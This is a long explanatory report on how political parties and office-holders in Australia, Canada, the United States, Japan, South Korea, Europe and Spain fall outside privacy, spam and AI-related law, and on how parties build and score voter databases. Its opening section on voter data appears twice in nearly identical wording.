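# Exemptions of Political Parties and Office-Holders from Data and AI Law

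## Parties, voter data and the laws that may not reach them

Privacy law, usually called data protection law in Europe, governs how organisations collect, use, store and share information about identifiable people. Most democracies have such a law, and an independent data regulator, usually a privacy or information commissioner, enforces it against shops, banks, charities and employers. In several democracies, the law does not cover political parties. Australia's Parliament explicitly exempted parties in 2000, and Canada's federal parties fall outside both main federal privacy acts. Elected representatives are often partly exempt too. A party exemption is any rule or gap that leaves a political party outside a law that binds other organisations, whether that law covers privacy, spam, telemarketing or AI.

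The exemptions matter mostly because of voter databases, the files that parties keep on voters. These combine the official voter list with canvassing notes, bought data and predictions. The practice predates social media. The Republican National Committee (RNC) in the United States had its first nationwide voter file in 1992 and began adding other information in 2001, according to the RNC's *Data Guide for County Parties*. A party can build up data over the long term, while candidates come and go, according to the guide. American campaigns now use data on more than 200 million people of voting age, according to Reuters' *How political campaigns use your data in elections*, and some profiles contain thousands of data points.

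### How one voter's record grows

The steps below lead from an ordinary voter's name to a tailored message. The evidence for them comes from several countries, and not every party takes all of them.

Parties' records on voters start with the electoral roll, the official list of voters (in Canada, the list of electors), which election authorities give them. In Australia the roll includes each voter's name, address, date of birth and gender, according to *Political parties and elections*, by the national data regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). *Democracy disrupted?* (2018), by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), put the full British register at about 40 million names and addresses. British parties can also get a "marked register", which shows who voted in past elections but not whom they voted for.

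British Columbia's parties can get similar lists while people are still voting, which lets them check whether their known supporters have turned out, according to *Full Disclosure* (McEvoy, 2019), an investigation of the province's three main parties by its privacy commissioner at the time.

Election law usually restricts what a party may do with the electoral roll, even where privacy law does not apply to the party. In Australia, using roll data for a commercial purpose is an offence, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC). But these restrictions cover only the roll. Data that the party adds to it is regulated only by privacy law, so it is unregulated where that law exempts the party.

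In British Columbia, volunteer canvassers typically record a voter's phone number and email address, how far the voter supports the party, which issues matter to them and whether they would put up a lawn sign. McEvoy found that Liberal and New Democrat canvassers might also record gender, ethnicity, language and religion based on what they observed at the door, without telling the voter. Liberal canvassers also asked whether the rest of the household shared the voter's views.

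Parties also buy data about voters. The best evidence comes from Britain, because voters there have a legal right to see the files parties hold on them. Crowe, Rice and Delli Santi (2020) encouraged people to ask parties for copies of their files for *Who Do They Think We Are?*, a study for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group.

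## Parties, voter data and the laws that may not reach them

Privacy law, which Europeans usually call data protection law, governs how organisations collect, use, store and share information about identifiable people. Most democracies have such a law, and an independent regulator, usually a privacy or information commissioner, enforces it against shops, banks, charities and employers. In several democracies, the law does not cover political parties. Australia's Parliament exempted its political parties by name in 2000, and Canada's federal parties fall outside both of the main federal privacy acts. Elected representatives are often partly exempt too. A party exemption is any rule or gap that leaves a political party outside a law that binds other organisations, including laws on privacy, spam, telemarketing and AI.

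The exemptions matter mostly because parties keep their own voter databases, which combine the official list of voters with canvassing notes, purchased data and predictions. The Republican National Committee (RNC) in the United States created its first nationwide voter file in 1992 and began adding other information in 2001, according to the RNC's *Data Guide for County Parties*. Campaigns in the United States now use data on more than 200 million people of voting age, according to Reuters' *How political campaigns use your data in elections*, and some profiles contain thousands of data points.

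### How one voter's record grows

Few parties take every step that follows, and the evidence for the steps comes from several countries.

Parties' voter data starts with the electoral roll, the official list of voters (called the list of electors in Canada), which election authorities give them. In Australia, the roll supplies each voter's name, address, date of birth and gender, according to *Political parties and elections* by the national data regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). *Democracy disrupted?* (2018), by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), puts the full British register at about 40 million names and addresses. British parties can also get a "marked register", which shows who voted in past elections but not how they voted. In British Columbia, parties can get lists of who has voted while voting is still going on, and so check whether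 their known supporters have turned out, according to McEvoy (2019), *Full Disclosure*, an investigation of the province's three main parties by its privacy commissioner at the time.

Election law often restricts what a party may do with the electoral roll, even where privacy law does not apply to the party. Australia makes commercial use of roll data an offence, as the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) explains. But these restrictions cover only the roll, not the information a party adds to it.

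When a canvasser then visits a voter in British Columbia, they typically write down the voter's phone number, email address, level of support for the party and the issues that matter to them. McEvoy found that Liberal and New Democrat canvassers might also record gender, ethnicity, language and religion based on what they observed on the doorstep, without telling the voter. Liberal canvassers also asked whether the rest of the household shared the voter's views.

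Parties also buy data. The best evidence comes from Britain, where voters have a legal right to see their files. For *Who Do They Think We Are?* (Crowe, Rice and Delli Santi, 2020), the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group encouraged people to ask the parties for copies. Labour's files ran to as many as 100 pages per person, in over 80 categories. They included estimates of the voter's income, whether they had children, and how likely they were to answer the door after 5pm on a weekday. The Conservatives had bought most of their estimates from Experian, a credit reference agency, including one of how likely a person was to read the Daily Mail. In British Columbia, by contrast, parties reported buying only lists of public phone numbers.

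After contacting her member of parliament, Samantha Floreani, an Australian digital rights advocate, found herself on the MP's mailing list. SBS News' *The 24-year-old rule that lets politicians use your data however they want* reports that she tried several times to unsubscribe without success. Australian law did not require the MP to let her unsubscribe. A constituent's message may also end up in a party database. The ALRC quotes a 2004 account in which electorate offices logged any contact from a constituent in the big parties' databases, along with signs that the person was a swinging voter.

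All of this feeds the persuasion score, which predicts how likely a voter is to be won over. Harvard D3's *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections* describes how the American industry produces one. Analysts survey a sample of voters, merge the answers with the voter file, and train a statistical model to predict the answers from the file. They then run the model on everyone else, so that each person on the file has a score for turnout, support and persuasion. If the survey finds many undecided voters among renters in their forties who have written in about hospitals, the model will raise the persuasion score of every voter who fits that description, including those who have never answered a poll. A loyal supporter would score high on support and low on persuasion.

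Versions of these scores appear in real party files. Labour's had a field named "LabTorySwitch" for the chance that a voter would move between parties, and McEvoy lists an "ease of persuasion" score among the data that parties in British Columbia hold. They can be badly wrong. When Crowe and colleagues asked people who had received their files to rate the files' accuracy, 57% chose "mostly" or "completely" inaccurate and 3% "completely accurate". The respondents had answered a privacy group's call, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

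Finally, parties use the scores to choose whose door to knock on, whom to phone and which advertisements to buy. They also upload supporters' email addresses to Facebook, which finds those people and others who resemble them. Microtargeting means using such data to send different messages to small groups or single voters. Dan Robertson, describing predictive modelling to Canada's Hill Times in 2022, said that after a voter had clicked three times on one of the campaign's Facebook advertisements, the campaign could send a volunteer round with "individually tailored talking points just for you". The political scientist Colin Bennett (2026) includes the quotation in his lecture *Federal Political Parties*, and expects AI to make targeting more precise by cutting the cost of producing each advertisement.

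### What an ordinary privacy law requires

The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, applies to political parties much as it does to companies. This makes it a useful baseline for identifying the obligations an exempt party avoids.

An organisation needs a lawful ground, such as consent or a task in the public interest, before it uses anyone's personal data. Data on political opinions, like data on health and religion, is specially protected and needs a further justification. British law provides one for registered parties, which may process political opinions where their political activities make it necessary, unless this is likely to cause substantial damage or distress or the voter has told them in writing to stop. This is not an exemption, because a party that relies on it is still subject to data protection law.

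Much depends, however, on how "necessary" is interpreted. Labour argued that its profiling served the public interest because it helped to elect Labour members of parliament, according to Open Rights Group's *ORG Takes Political Parties to Privacy Watchdog*. On that reading, almost any profiling would count as necessary.

The organisation must also tell people what it wants their data for and keep to that purpose. Someone who signs a party's petition has agreed to support the petition, and McEvoy held that any further use needs express consent. The data should be accurate, and the organisation should delete it when it is no longer needed. Two of McEvoy's investigators asked the parties for the files held on them, and the Liberal Party sent information it had collected more than a decade earlier.

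Under British law, an organisation that loses personal data may have to report the breach to the regulator and, in serious cases, warn the people affected. Digital Rights Watch's *Political party exemptions from the Privacy Act* (2025) points out that Australian parties are also exempt from a similar duty. Parties do not obviously keep data more safely than other organisations. Thousands of volunteers join a campaign and leave after polling day, and British Columbia's Liberals had never audited who was looking at their database.

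People can see what an organisation holds about them and ask for corrections. In 2019 parties in British Columbia wanted to withhold their predictions about voters as confidential commercial information, and McEvoy concluded that the law probably did not let them. In Britain an organisation normally has one month to reply to a request. During the 2024 election 1,746 people used an online tool to ask Reform UK for their data and demand that it stop using the data. The party missed the deadline, then in October sent a standard message saying that it had no record of these people. The Good Law Project, a campaigning legal organisation, sued on behalf of 51 of them. In June 2026 the High Court refused to throw out the case, *Good Law Project Ltd v Reform UK Party Ltd*, and left it to a trial to decide whether the replies were adequate (Murray, 2026).

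A regulator that the organisation does not control enforces these duties. After its 2018 investigation, the ICO wrote to 11 parties with a list of things to put right and announced compulsory audits. Most Canadians have no such regulator to turn to when dealing with a federal party. They generally have no legal right to learn what its database holds on them, to correct it or to be removed from it, according to *Liberal Party of Canada v. The Complainants, 2024 BCSC 814*, a briefing by the Canadian internet rights group OpenMedia.

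### Three ways for a party to fall outside

A named exemption is a provision that lists parties or political activity as not covered by the law. Australia's Privacy Act is the plainest example. It has a section headed "Political acts and practices are exempt" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The ALRC's *Exemption for registered political parties, political acts and practices* explains that the Act's definition of an "organisation" also excludes registered parties.

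A scope gap arises when a law is limited to something that leaves parties out, such as commercial activity or public bodies. It can exist even if no legislator ever voted to exempt parties. Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector applies to commercial activity, and the federal Privacy Commissioner takes the view that parties do not engage in it. The separate act for government does not cover them either. British Columbia's law is not limited to commercial activity, so McEvoy could investigate.

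Under self-written rules, a party must follow only a privacy policy that it drafts itself. Canada adopted this scheme for federal parties in March 2026, after years of litigation. A party's policy must name a privacy officer, list the types of information the party handles, give examples of how it handles them and describe staff training. Bennett objects that the scheme sets no outside standard for what a party may collect, keep or disclose. The party also has no duty to show voters their data or correct it unless its own policy provides for this.

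Australia combines these forms. Its Spam Act does not cover non-commercial email, whoever sends it, which is a scope gap. Registered parties also have a named exemption from most of the spam and telemarketing rules.

### The party, the representative and the department

One politician may be a party member, an elected representative and a minister, and the law can treat each role differently. In Australia a registered party is entirely exempt from the Privacy Act. An elected representative (a member of parliament or a local councillor) is exempt only for political activity, which covers elections, referendums and other parts of the political process in which they take part. Contractors and volunteers share the exemption when they do such work for a party or a representative. A minister must obey the Act for personal information handled as a minister. The rules for a constituent's letter therefore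 depend on whether the politician handles it as a representative or as a minister.

British elected representatives are responsible for their constituents' data separately from their party. Under the ICO's *Guidance for the use of personal data by elected representatives* (2022), a representative who helps a constituent with a problem must get that person's consent before adding them to a newsletter list. Floreani was never given that choice. If a member loses their seat, the usual legal basis for holding the most sensitive casework data lasts only until the fourth day after the election.

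A government department, unlike a party, can compel people to hand over information for tax or benefits, and public-sector privacy law normally binds the department. A party that wins office does not gain a right to the tax files through its own exemption. Cases are harder when information moves from one role to another, such as when someone's request to a representative for help is entered in the party's database.

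### Why an exemption from data law can also cover AI

Much of what campaigns do with AI involves processing personal data. A persuasion score, for example, is a prediction about a named person. British parties told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that such inferences were not personal information because they were guesses, not facts. The ICO rejected this argument. Once a party attaches a guess to an individual, the guess is personal data and the full set of data protection duties applies. The same reasoning covers a language model that drafts a different letter for each voter, since the model has to use something in that voter's record.

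Privacy statutes also contain some rules on automated systems. The GDPR defines profiling, gives people an absolute right to object to profiling for marketing, and limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2018 the ICO thought that political microtargeting might count as such a decision, in which case a party would need the voter's explicit consent. A party exempt from the privacy statute is also exempt from these provisions, even if the exemption doesn't mention AI. Where the provisions do apply, parties may not comply. In *What Do Political Parties Really Know About You?*, written for Open Rights Group, Baker (2025) found no British party prepared to honour a request to opt out of automated profiling.

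How far the exemption extends depends partly on who runs the software. Australia's exemption covers a party's contractors when they do political work. In Canada, companies that work for federal parties must still follow the commercial privacy law, which does not apply to the parties themselves. Some uses of AI also involve no voter data. If a party uses a model to write one leaflet and posts it to every address in the country, privacy law hardly regulates the text, even where the party is fully subject to that law.

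## Where parties are exempt from data law and where they are not

A party's legal duties over its voter database depend on where it operates, and in a federation they can change at a provincial or state border. The deciding provision is usually only a clause or two long, and its wording determines whether the exemption covers everything the party does or only certain activities.

### Australia's Privacy Act

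The Privacy Act's definition of an "organisation" excludes registered parties, so the Act does not cover anything they do with personal information. A registered party could sell its canvassing notes without breaching the Act, though electoral law would still restrict what it could do with any electoral roll data in them. According to the ALRC, "registered" means registered under Part XI of the Commonwealth Electoral Act. On that wording, a party that contests only state elections and has no federal registration does not qualify for the exemption.

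The narrower exemption for representatives, contractors and volunteers is in section 7C. In the text on the Federal Register of Legislation, a representative's activity qualifies if it is "for any purpose in connection with" an election, a referendum or their own part in "another aspect of the political process". The section also covers subcontractors, but it covers volunteers only when they act for a registered party with its authority. According to a note at the end of the section, if any of these people use or disclose information in some other way, including by selling it, the rest of the Act applies to them as normal.

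Summaries of section 7C tend to make it sound wider than it is. The OAIC describes volunteers for a political representative as exempt, but the section mentions only volunteers for registered parties, so someone who helps an independent member of parliament falls outside it. SBS News' *Politicians, Privacy, and You* includes candidates among the exempt, though the section does not name them. A party's candidate will usually be acting for the party, but an independent challenger who holds no seat has no exemption equivalent to the incumbent's.

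In practice the difference may be small. Most private bodies with a turnover of $3 million or less are outside the Act, as are individuals acting outside a business. But a small operator loses this exemption if it pays to collect people's information or discloses it for a benefit. An independent's campaign company that bought a file of voter data could therefore come under the Act, while a registered party that bought the same file would not.

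The Act also exempts journalism, but only while the media organisation is "publicly committed to observe standards" that deal with privacy. Section 7C sets no such condition for politicians. Exempt bodies can choose to follow the Act's privacy principles, but no party or representative had done so by October 2025, according to Digital Rights Watch. A company that seriously interferes with someone's privacy faces a maximum penalty of at least $50 million.

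### Australian texts, emails and phone calls

Australia's Spam Act requires anyone who sends a commercial message to have the recipient's consent, identify themselves and provide a working way to unsubscribe. None of these rules apply to a text asking for someone's vote, because it is not a commercial message.

The Federal Register of Legislation's *Spam Act 2003* (2003), as compiled in 2016, names registered parties in a narrower exemption, which covers messages about goods or services that the party itself supplies, such as a ticket to a fundraising dinner. The party does not need consent or an unsubscribe link for these messages, but it must still identify who authorised them. Government bodies and registered charities have the same exemption, but independent members and candidates do not.

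Samantha Floreani could not get off her MP's mailing list, which SBS News attributes to a political exemption in the Spam Act. Unless the newsletter was selling something, the more likely explanation is that the Act covers only commercial messages. Repealing the exemption alone would therefore do little about the political texts that Australians complain about at every election.

Australians can put their number on a national Do Not Call Register, and telemarketers may not ring a listed number without consent. The schedule to the *Do Not Call Register Act 2006* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2006), also as compiled in 2016, exempts calls to raise money for electoral or political purposes if they are made by registered parties, independent members of a parliament or local council, or candidates. A challenger without a seat is therefore treated the same as an incumbent. The Act does not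 apply to non-commercial calls, such as those asking how somebody intends to vote.

The two acts also do not apply where they would infringe the implied freedom of political communication, which Australia's High Court has derived from the constitution. So even without the named exemptions, a party could argue that the consent rules should not apply to its messages.

### The Canadian provinces

Since March 2026, Canada's federal parties have followed rules they wrote themselves. Provincial parties are subject to provincial law, but according to Bennett, only British Columbia and Quebec have a privacy statute that covers them.

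British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) has no clause about political parties, but it applies to "organizations". *Privacy Considerations for Political Parties* (2024), a memo by the province's Freedom of Information and Privacy Association (FIPA), explains that parties qualify because they are unincorporated associations. None of the exceptions in section 3(2) exempts them. Section 6(1) therefore prohibits a party from collecting, using or disclosing someone's information unless the person consents, expressly or by implication, or the Act makes consent unnecessary. McEvoy's investigation of the three main parties relied on these general provisions. Section 3(2) does exempt members of the Legislative Assembly, but only for information related to their functions as members.

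Quebec deliberately extended its private-sector privacy act to provincial parties and candidates, with certain exemptions, in a 2021 reform known as Law 25. The reform did this through the Election Act, which determines how far the privacy rules apply. The Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's data regulator, enforces them.

Alberta's Personal Information Protection Act resembles British Columbia's act of the same name in most respects, but section 4 excludes personal information that registered parties and their constituency associations collect, use or disclose. It also excludes personal information that candidates handle only to campaign for office.

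In April 2026, a group called the Centurion Project put the names and addresses of 2.9 million Albertans online. The data appeared to come from a party's copy of the electoral roll. In the OIPC of Alberta's *Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta issues statement regarding unauthorized distribution* (2026), the commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the office had no jurisdiction over roll data disclosed by a party. McLeod could investigate only if the group was subject to the Act.

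Alberta does regulate the voter list. Section 18 of its Election Act requires the chief electoral officer to supply the list to parties, to members of the legislature who belong to no party and, in some circumstances, to people who may stand as candidates. The act also controls how they can use it. Since the leak, the government has tightened these controls but left the exemption in place. In September it issued a temporary regulation that limited the lists given to parties to the number of voters in each area (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach*). The lists had previously included names, home addresses, phone numbers and a unique identifier for each voter.

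Bill 44 followed with a permanent scheme. Parties, members and candidates will have to pay a refundable deposit before they get the list, and misusing it can bring a fine of up to $1 million, two years in jail, or both. The Government of Alberta's *Protecting personal information and public safety* (2026) adds that the Election Commissioner will be able to order a party to tell people that their information has been compromised. The bill will also let parties see which voters have already cast a special or advance ballot.

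Bill 44 received royal assent on 3 December 2026, but most of it awaits proclamation, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta's voter privacy and fatality inquiries bill gets royal assent* (2026). The temporary regulation expires at the end of the month. Elections Alberta had recommended going further than the bill by asking voters for explicit consent before adding their details to the lists that parties receive. The government's account of the bill includes no right for Albertans to see what a party has recorded about them. For decades, McLeod's office has asked for the privacy act to cover parties.

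Bennett describes Canada's federal parties as largely exempt from the country's federal spam and telemarketing laws. The anti-spam law covers commercial messages, and its regulations also exempt a message from a party or candidate if its main purpose is to ask for a political contribution. Parties, candidates and their associations may call numbers on the national do-not-call list, but they must keep their own lists of people who have asked them to stop. Australia requires less of parties that call to ask for votes.

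### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law from which a party would need an exemption. The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has authority mostly over for-profit companies.

About 20 states have passed general consumer privacy laws, but most of these laws do not cover parties. California's applies to a "business", meaning roughly an entity run for the financial benefit of its owners. A party committee has no owners, so the law does not cover it. Other states' laws apply more widely but exempt non-profits.

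Virginia explicitly exempts political organizations from its Consumer Data Protection Act. The Act, passed in 2021, originally exempted non-profits but defined them through a list of legal forms and federal tax categories that omitted section 527 of the tax code, which covers party committees. In 2022 the legislature added "any political organization" to the definition. The new wording covers any party, committee, association or fund that exists primarily to influence who wins or is appointed to public office, which would include an independent spending group. The change took effect that July, six months before the rest of the Act, so political committees in Virginia never had to comply.

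The data laws of a few states, including Colorado, have no blanket exemption for non-profits. They would cover a party only if it met their other tests, such as conducting business in the state and handling data on a large number of residents. Whether campaigning counts as conducting business is unclear.

American rules on calls and emails have similar gaps. The federal Do Not Call rules apply to sales calls, so campaigns may call registered numbers. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal email law, covers messages whose primary purpose is to advertise a commercial product or service, which excludes most campaign email.

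Robocalls are the main exception. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits automated and prerecorded calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, and it does not exempt political calls. After Congress allowed robocalls that collect government-backed debts, political consultants challenged the ban in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*. They argued that the law discriminated between kinds of speech by allowing calls from debt collectors but not from campaigns. In 2020 the Supreme Court agreed that the debt exception was unconstitutional, but it removed only the exception, so the ban still applied to the consultants' calls.

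In a second ruling, *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Court held that an automatic dialler under the Act must use a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts people from a stored voter file generally does not use one, so most campaign texts no longer need consent under that part of the law.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's privacy statute, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, has an independent regulator. Article 57 exempts the press, professional writers, religious bodies and political bodies from the Act's chapter of duties on private bodies. A political body is exempt when it handles information for political activities, including activities incidental to them. An exempt body must still try to keep the data secure, deal with complaints and publish what it is doing about both, but the regulator does not enforce this duty in the ordinary way.

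Another article extends the protection to a party's suppliers by barring the regulator from using its powers against a business for giving personal information to a political body that will use it for political activities. A data broker selling to a Japanese party is therefore better protected than one selling to a Canadian federal party, because the Canadian broker remains subject to the commercial privacy law.

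Japan is stricter than Australia about election email. Since Japan first allowed online campaigning in 2013, only parties and candidates have been allowed to send campaign emails to voters. They may send these emails only to people who have agreed, or who already receive their regular mailings and have not objected.

South Korea's exemption is much smaller. Under Article 58 of its Personal Information Protection Act, most of the Act does not apply to information that the press collects for reporting, religious organisations for missionary work, or political parties for nominating candidates. A party using the exemption must still keep the information secure and use as little of it as it can, for as short a time as it can. The exemption does not cover files that a party builds on voters, and the Act treats political opinions and party membership as sensitive information that normally requires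 separate consent.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The GDPR has no exemption for parties. Article 9 gives data on political opinions special protection, but several of its exceptions help parties. One lets a non-profit body with a political aim handle such data about its members, former members and people in regular contact with it, provided that it does not share the data outside the body without consent. Another covers opinions that a person has clearly made public. A third allows national law to authorise processing for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards.

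A party can therefore keep a membership list fairly easily, but it needs a further legal ground to record the opinions of voters who have never contacted it. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 gives registered parties such a ground, described earlier, which covers campaigning, fundraising, political surveys and casework.

European courts have also applied the GDPR to predictions about voters and to the work of parliaments. Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate which party individual Austrians were likely to favour, so that it could sell address lists for election advertising. A man who learned that it had linked him to a party he disliked sued for damages. In *Österreichische Post* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice held that people can get compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if it harmed them, but that the harm need not be serious. In 2020 the Court ruled that the petitions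 committee of the parliament in Hesse, a German state, had to comply with the GDPR, including the right of access.

In Britain, political messages also count as direct marketing. A party needs consent to send marketing emails or texts to individuals, and it must stop when they object. In 2021 the Information Commissioner fined the Conservative Party £10,000 for sending 51 emails to people who had not agreed to receive them. The same emails would not have broken Australian, Canadian or American spam laws unless they were selling something.

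### Spain's attempt at a political exception

The GDPR leaves member states some room to help their parties. Its preamble states that the law may permit parties to compile data on people's political opinions in the public interest where the democratic system requires it, provided that appropriate safeguards are established. In December 2018 Spain's parliament used this passage almost word for word in a new article of its electoral law, 58 bis. The article's first paragraph treated parties' collection of political opinions during their electoral activities as protected by the public interest "only when adequate safeguards are offered", but did not specify any safeguards.

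Critics feared that parties would comb social media to build profiles of voters. In March 2019, the Spanish data regulator published a circular in which it interpreted the paragraph narrowly and listed its own safeguards. The same month, Spain's ombudsman, the Defensor del Pueblo, challenged the paragraph before the Constitutional Court. The paragraph was still in force at the general election in April.

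The Court struck it down unanimously on 22 May 2019, in judgment 76/2019, because of three defects. Parliament had not identified the public interest that justified restricting a fundamental right, beyond a general reference to elections. It had not specified when or how parties could collect the data, and it had left the safeguards out of the statute. The government's side argued that the GDPR, other legislation or the regulator could provide the safeguards. The Court replied that the law authorising the interference must itself contain them, because otherwise citizens could not know the limits on what parties might do.

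The judgment did not decide whether a more carefully drafted law could let parties collect voters' opinions. The rest of the article remains in force because the ombudsman challenged only the first paragraph. Spanish parties can still use personal data from websites and other public sources for political activities during an election period. Under the article, election messages sent by email or messaging apps are not commercial communications, so Spain's spam rules do not apply to them. The messages must be labelled as electoral, and recipients must have a simple, free way to object.

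### Is Australia almost alone?

Voters usually have no right to see the data an exempt party holds on them or to be told if it leaks. FIPA's *2026 information misuse puts you at risk* (2026) compares Canada's federal rules with Alberta's on this point.

| Place | Form of exemption | Who it covers | Who enforces privacy law against parties | Breach notice | Right of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
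| Australia | Named exemption | Registered parties for everything; representatives, contractors and party volunteers for political activity | No one | No | No |
| Canada (federal) | Self-written rules | Federal parties and people acting for them | Election authorities, for the policy only | Not in the March 2026 law | Only if the party's policy grants it |
| British Columbia | None for parties | Members of the legislature, in that role | Provincial data regulator | No general duty in the Act | Yes |
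| Quebec | Partial exceptions | Provincial parties and candidates | Provincial data regulator | Under the privacy act, subject to the exceptions | Under the privacy act, subject to the exceptions |
| Alberta | Named exemption | Registered parties, constituency associations, candidates | No one; election authorities police the roll | On the Election Commissioner's order, once in force | No |
| United States | Scope gaps; named exemption in Virginia | Parties and most campaign groups | Generally no one | State laws, for limited types of data | Generally no |
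| Japan | Named exemption | Political bodies, for political activity | Generally no one | No | No |
| South Korea | Named exemption, narrow | Parties, when nominating candidates | National data regulator | Yes, outside nominations | Yes, outside nominations |
| European Union | None | No one | National data regulators | Yes, above a threshold of risk | Yes |
| United Kingdom | None | No one | National data regulator | Yes, above a threshold of risk | Yes |

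Digital Rights Watch calls Australia "one of the only countries in the OECD" to exempt political parties from privacy law. The claim is defensible by a count of countries, since the GDPR alone covers more than 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Bennett's claim that privacy rules apply to parties in most democracies other than the United States also holds up by that measure.

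Counting countries is misleading, however. Canada, Japan and the United States, three of the seven large advanced economies in the G7, also leave their national parties outside ordinary privacy law. Together with Australia they have more than 500 million people, about as many as the EU and Britain combined. Japan is the hardest to reconcile with the claim because, like Australia, it has a general privacy statute, a regulator and a named exemption.

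Australia's exemption is unusually broad because it covers registered parties whatever they do. Japan's depends on what a political body is using the information for, and South Korea's covers only a single task. Alberta's clause comes closest to Australia's, but it applies only in that province.

Laws that cover parties do not always cover politicians. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 applies to parties as it does to other private bodies, but it excludes members of parliament acting in their official capacity. New Zealanders therefore have a right to request the file a party holds on them, but not a letter they sent to their MP's office.

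## How Canada's federal parties stayed outside privacy law

For most of this century, the federal parties fell outside Canadian privacy law because of how Parliament had drafted two acts, not because any statute expressly exempted them. Since March 2026, federal law has expressly protected them from provincial privacy law, with effect backdated to May 2000. Parliament added this protection in stages, mostly in response to a case in which three people in British Columbia asked to see the parties' files on them.

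### A gap, then a duty to publish

The Privacy Act covers federal government bodies, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), passed in 2000, covers commercial activity. By the time the issue reached court, the federal Privacy Commissioner, a House of Commons committee and the Chief Electoral Officer, who runs federal elections, had all recommended extending PIPEDA to federal political parties. Every side in the case accepted that PIPEDA did not apply to them, according to the Supreme Court of British Columbia's decision in *Liberal Party of Canada v. The Complainants* (2024).

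Parliament chose a lighter rule in December 2018. Bill C-76, the Elections Modernization Act, made a published privacy policy a condition of registering as a party. The policy had to explain what types of information the party collected, how it used and protected that information, when it might sell it, and what training its staff received. It also had to cover online data and cookies, and name someone to contact with concerns.

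The law set no minimum standard for the parties' privacy policies, so a party could comply by accurately describing poor practices. Stéphane Perrault, the Chief Electoral Officer, told senators in 2023 that the policies "could be very lax". Nobody checked whether the parties followed their policies, and there was no penalty if they did not.

### Three people ask for their files

On 26 August 2019, three British Columbia residents wrote to the federal parties. They relied on the province's privacy act, PIPA, which entitles people to see the information an organisation holds on them and to learn how it has used that information and who has received it. The parties described what they held on each person and referred all three to their published policies.

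In December the three complained to the provincial privacy commissioner. The Centre for Digital Rights, a group founded by the businessman Jim Balsillie, was behind the complaint. Bennett lists it as one of five complaints the group took to different regulators, including the Competition Bureau and Elections Canada.

The parties replied that only the Canada Elections Act governed them. In a 2019 case about a local branch of the New Democratic Party (NDP), the commissioner had already held that PIPA covered federal parties. This time the commissioner referred the question to an outside adjudicator, David Loukidelis, who reached the same conclusion on 1 March 2022.

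Each party conceded that it was an unincorporated association, which PIPA counts as an "organization". PIPA does not apply where PIPEDA does, but everyone agreed that PIPEDA did not apply here. This gap in federal law meant that the provincial law could apply to the parties. Loukidelis added that Parliament could pass uniform rules that clearly displaced provincial law, but had not done so.

The Liberals, Conservatives and New Democrats asked the province's Supreme Court to quash the ruling. The commissioner's office suspended its investigation in the meantime, so it did not decide whether the parties had answered the three residents properly.

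### Bill C-47 and Bill C-65

In 2023, Parliament did roughly what Loukidelis had described. The government used Bill C-47, which implemented the budget, to add section 385.2 to the Canada Elections Act. The section allowed parties to collect, use and disclose personal information in line with their own policies, and placed no new duties on them. Its stated purpose was to provide a "national, uniform, exclusive and complete regime".

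Rachel Bendayan, a Liberal MP, told the Commons that the change confirmed what Parliament had always intended. Perrault, whom the government had not consulted on the change, told senators that the regime was not satisfactory. The Senate's legal committee concluded that the section created a framework for a possible future regime but did not establish one. The Senate voted down a senator's proposal that the section lapse after two years, and the bill received royal assent on 22 June 2023.

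The two sides in the court case had agreed to postpone their hearing so that the judge could consider the new section. In March 2024, a month before the rescheduled hearing, the government introduced Bill C-65. It would have replaced section 385.2 with almost identical wording and, according to the summary in the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Canada Elections Act* (2024), set new requirements for party privacy policies. The judge declined to consider a bill that might never become law, and it died before the 2025 election.

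### Why the parties lost in court

On 14 May 2024 Justice Gordon Weatherill dismissed the parties' case, the first in which a Canadian superior court had considered whether provincial privacy law could apply to federal parties. The parties did not dispute that the province had the power to pass PIPA, but argued that the Act could not apply to them.

The parties first asked the judge to read "organization" narrowly because courts presume that a legislature means to stay within its powers. Weatherill held that the presumption applies only where a word is genuinely ambiguous, and that "organization" was not ambiguous.

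The parties' main argument was federal paramountcy, the rule that a provincial law gives way to a conflicting federal law. One kind of conflict arises when nobody can obey both laws, but the parties wanted a looser test. They cited a case in which a federal authority had approved a waterfront structure taller than a municipal by-law allowed. The Supreme Court of Canada found a conflict even though the builder could have obeyed both by building lower.

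The complainants answered that the builder would have had to give up something federal law had already granted, whereas the parties would not. Weatherill agreed. The Canada Elections Act had no rule on access to party files, so a party could open its files without breaching the Act. The parties' own policies already let people ask for corrections.

The ruling would give voters a way to see their files and find out who had received them, but it did not require parties to get consent before opening a file. PIPA allows an organisation to collect and use information without consent where another law authorises it. Weatherill treated the Canada Elections Act as such a law, which left the parties "free to collect and use personal information as they have been".

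A provincial law also gives way if it frustrates the purpose of a federal one. Parliament had repeatedly refused to put the parties under PIPEDA, and the parties argued that this showed it intended the Chief Electoral Officer to be their only privacy regulator. Weatherill required clear proof of such a purpose and did not find it. The Chief Electoral Officer could check that a party had a privacy policy, but had no power over how it collected data. The judge reasoned that Parliament would have created an exclusive regime if it had wanted one.

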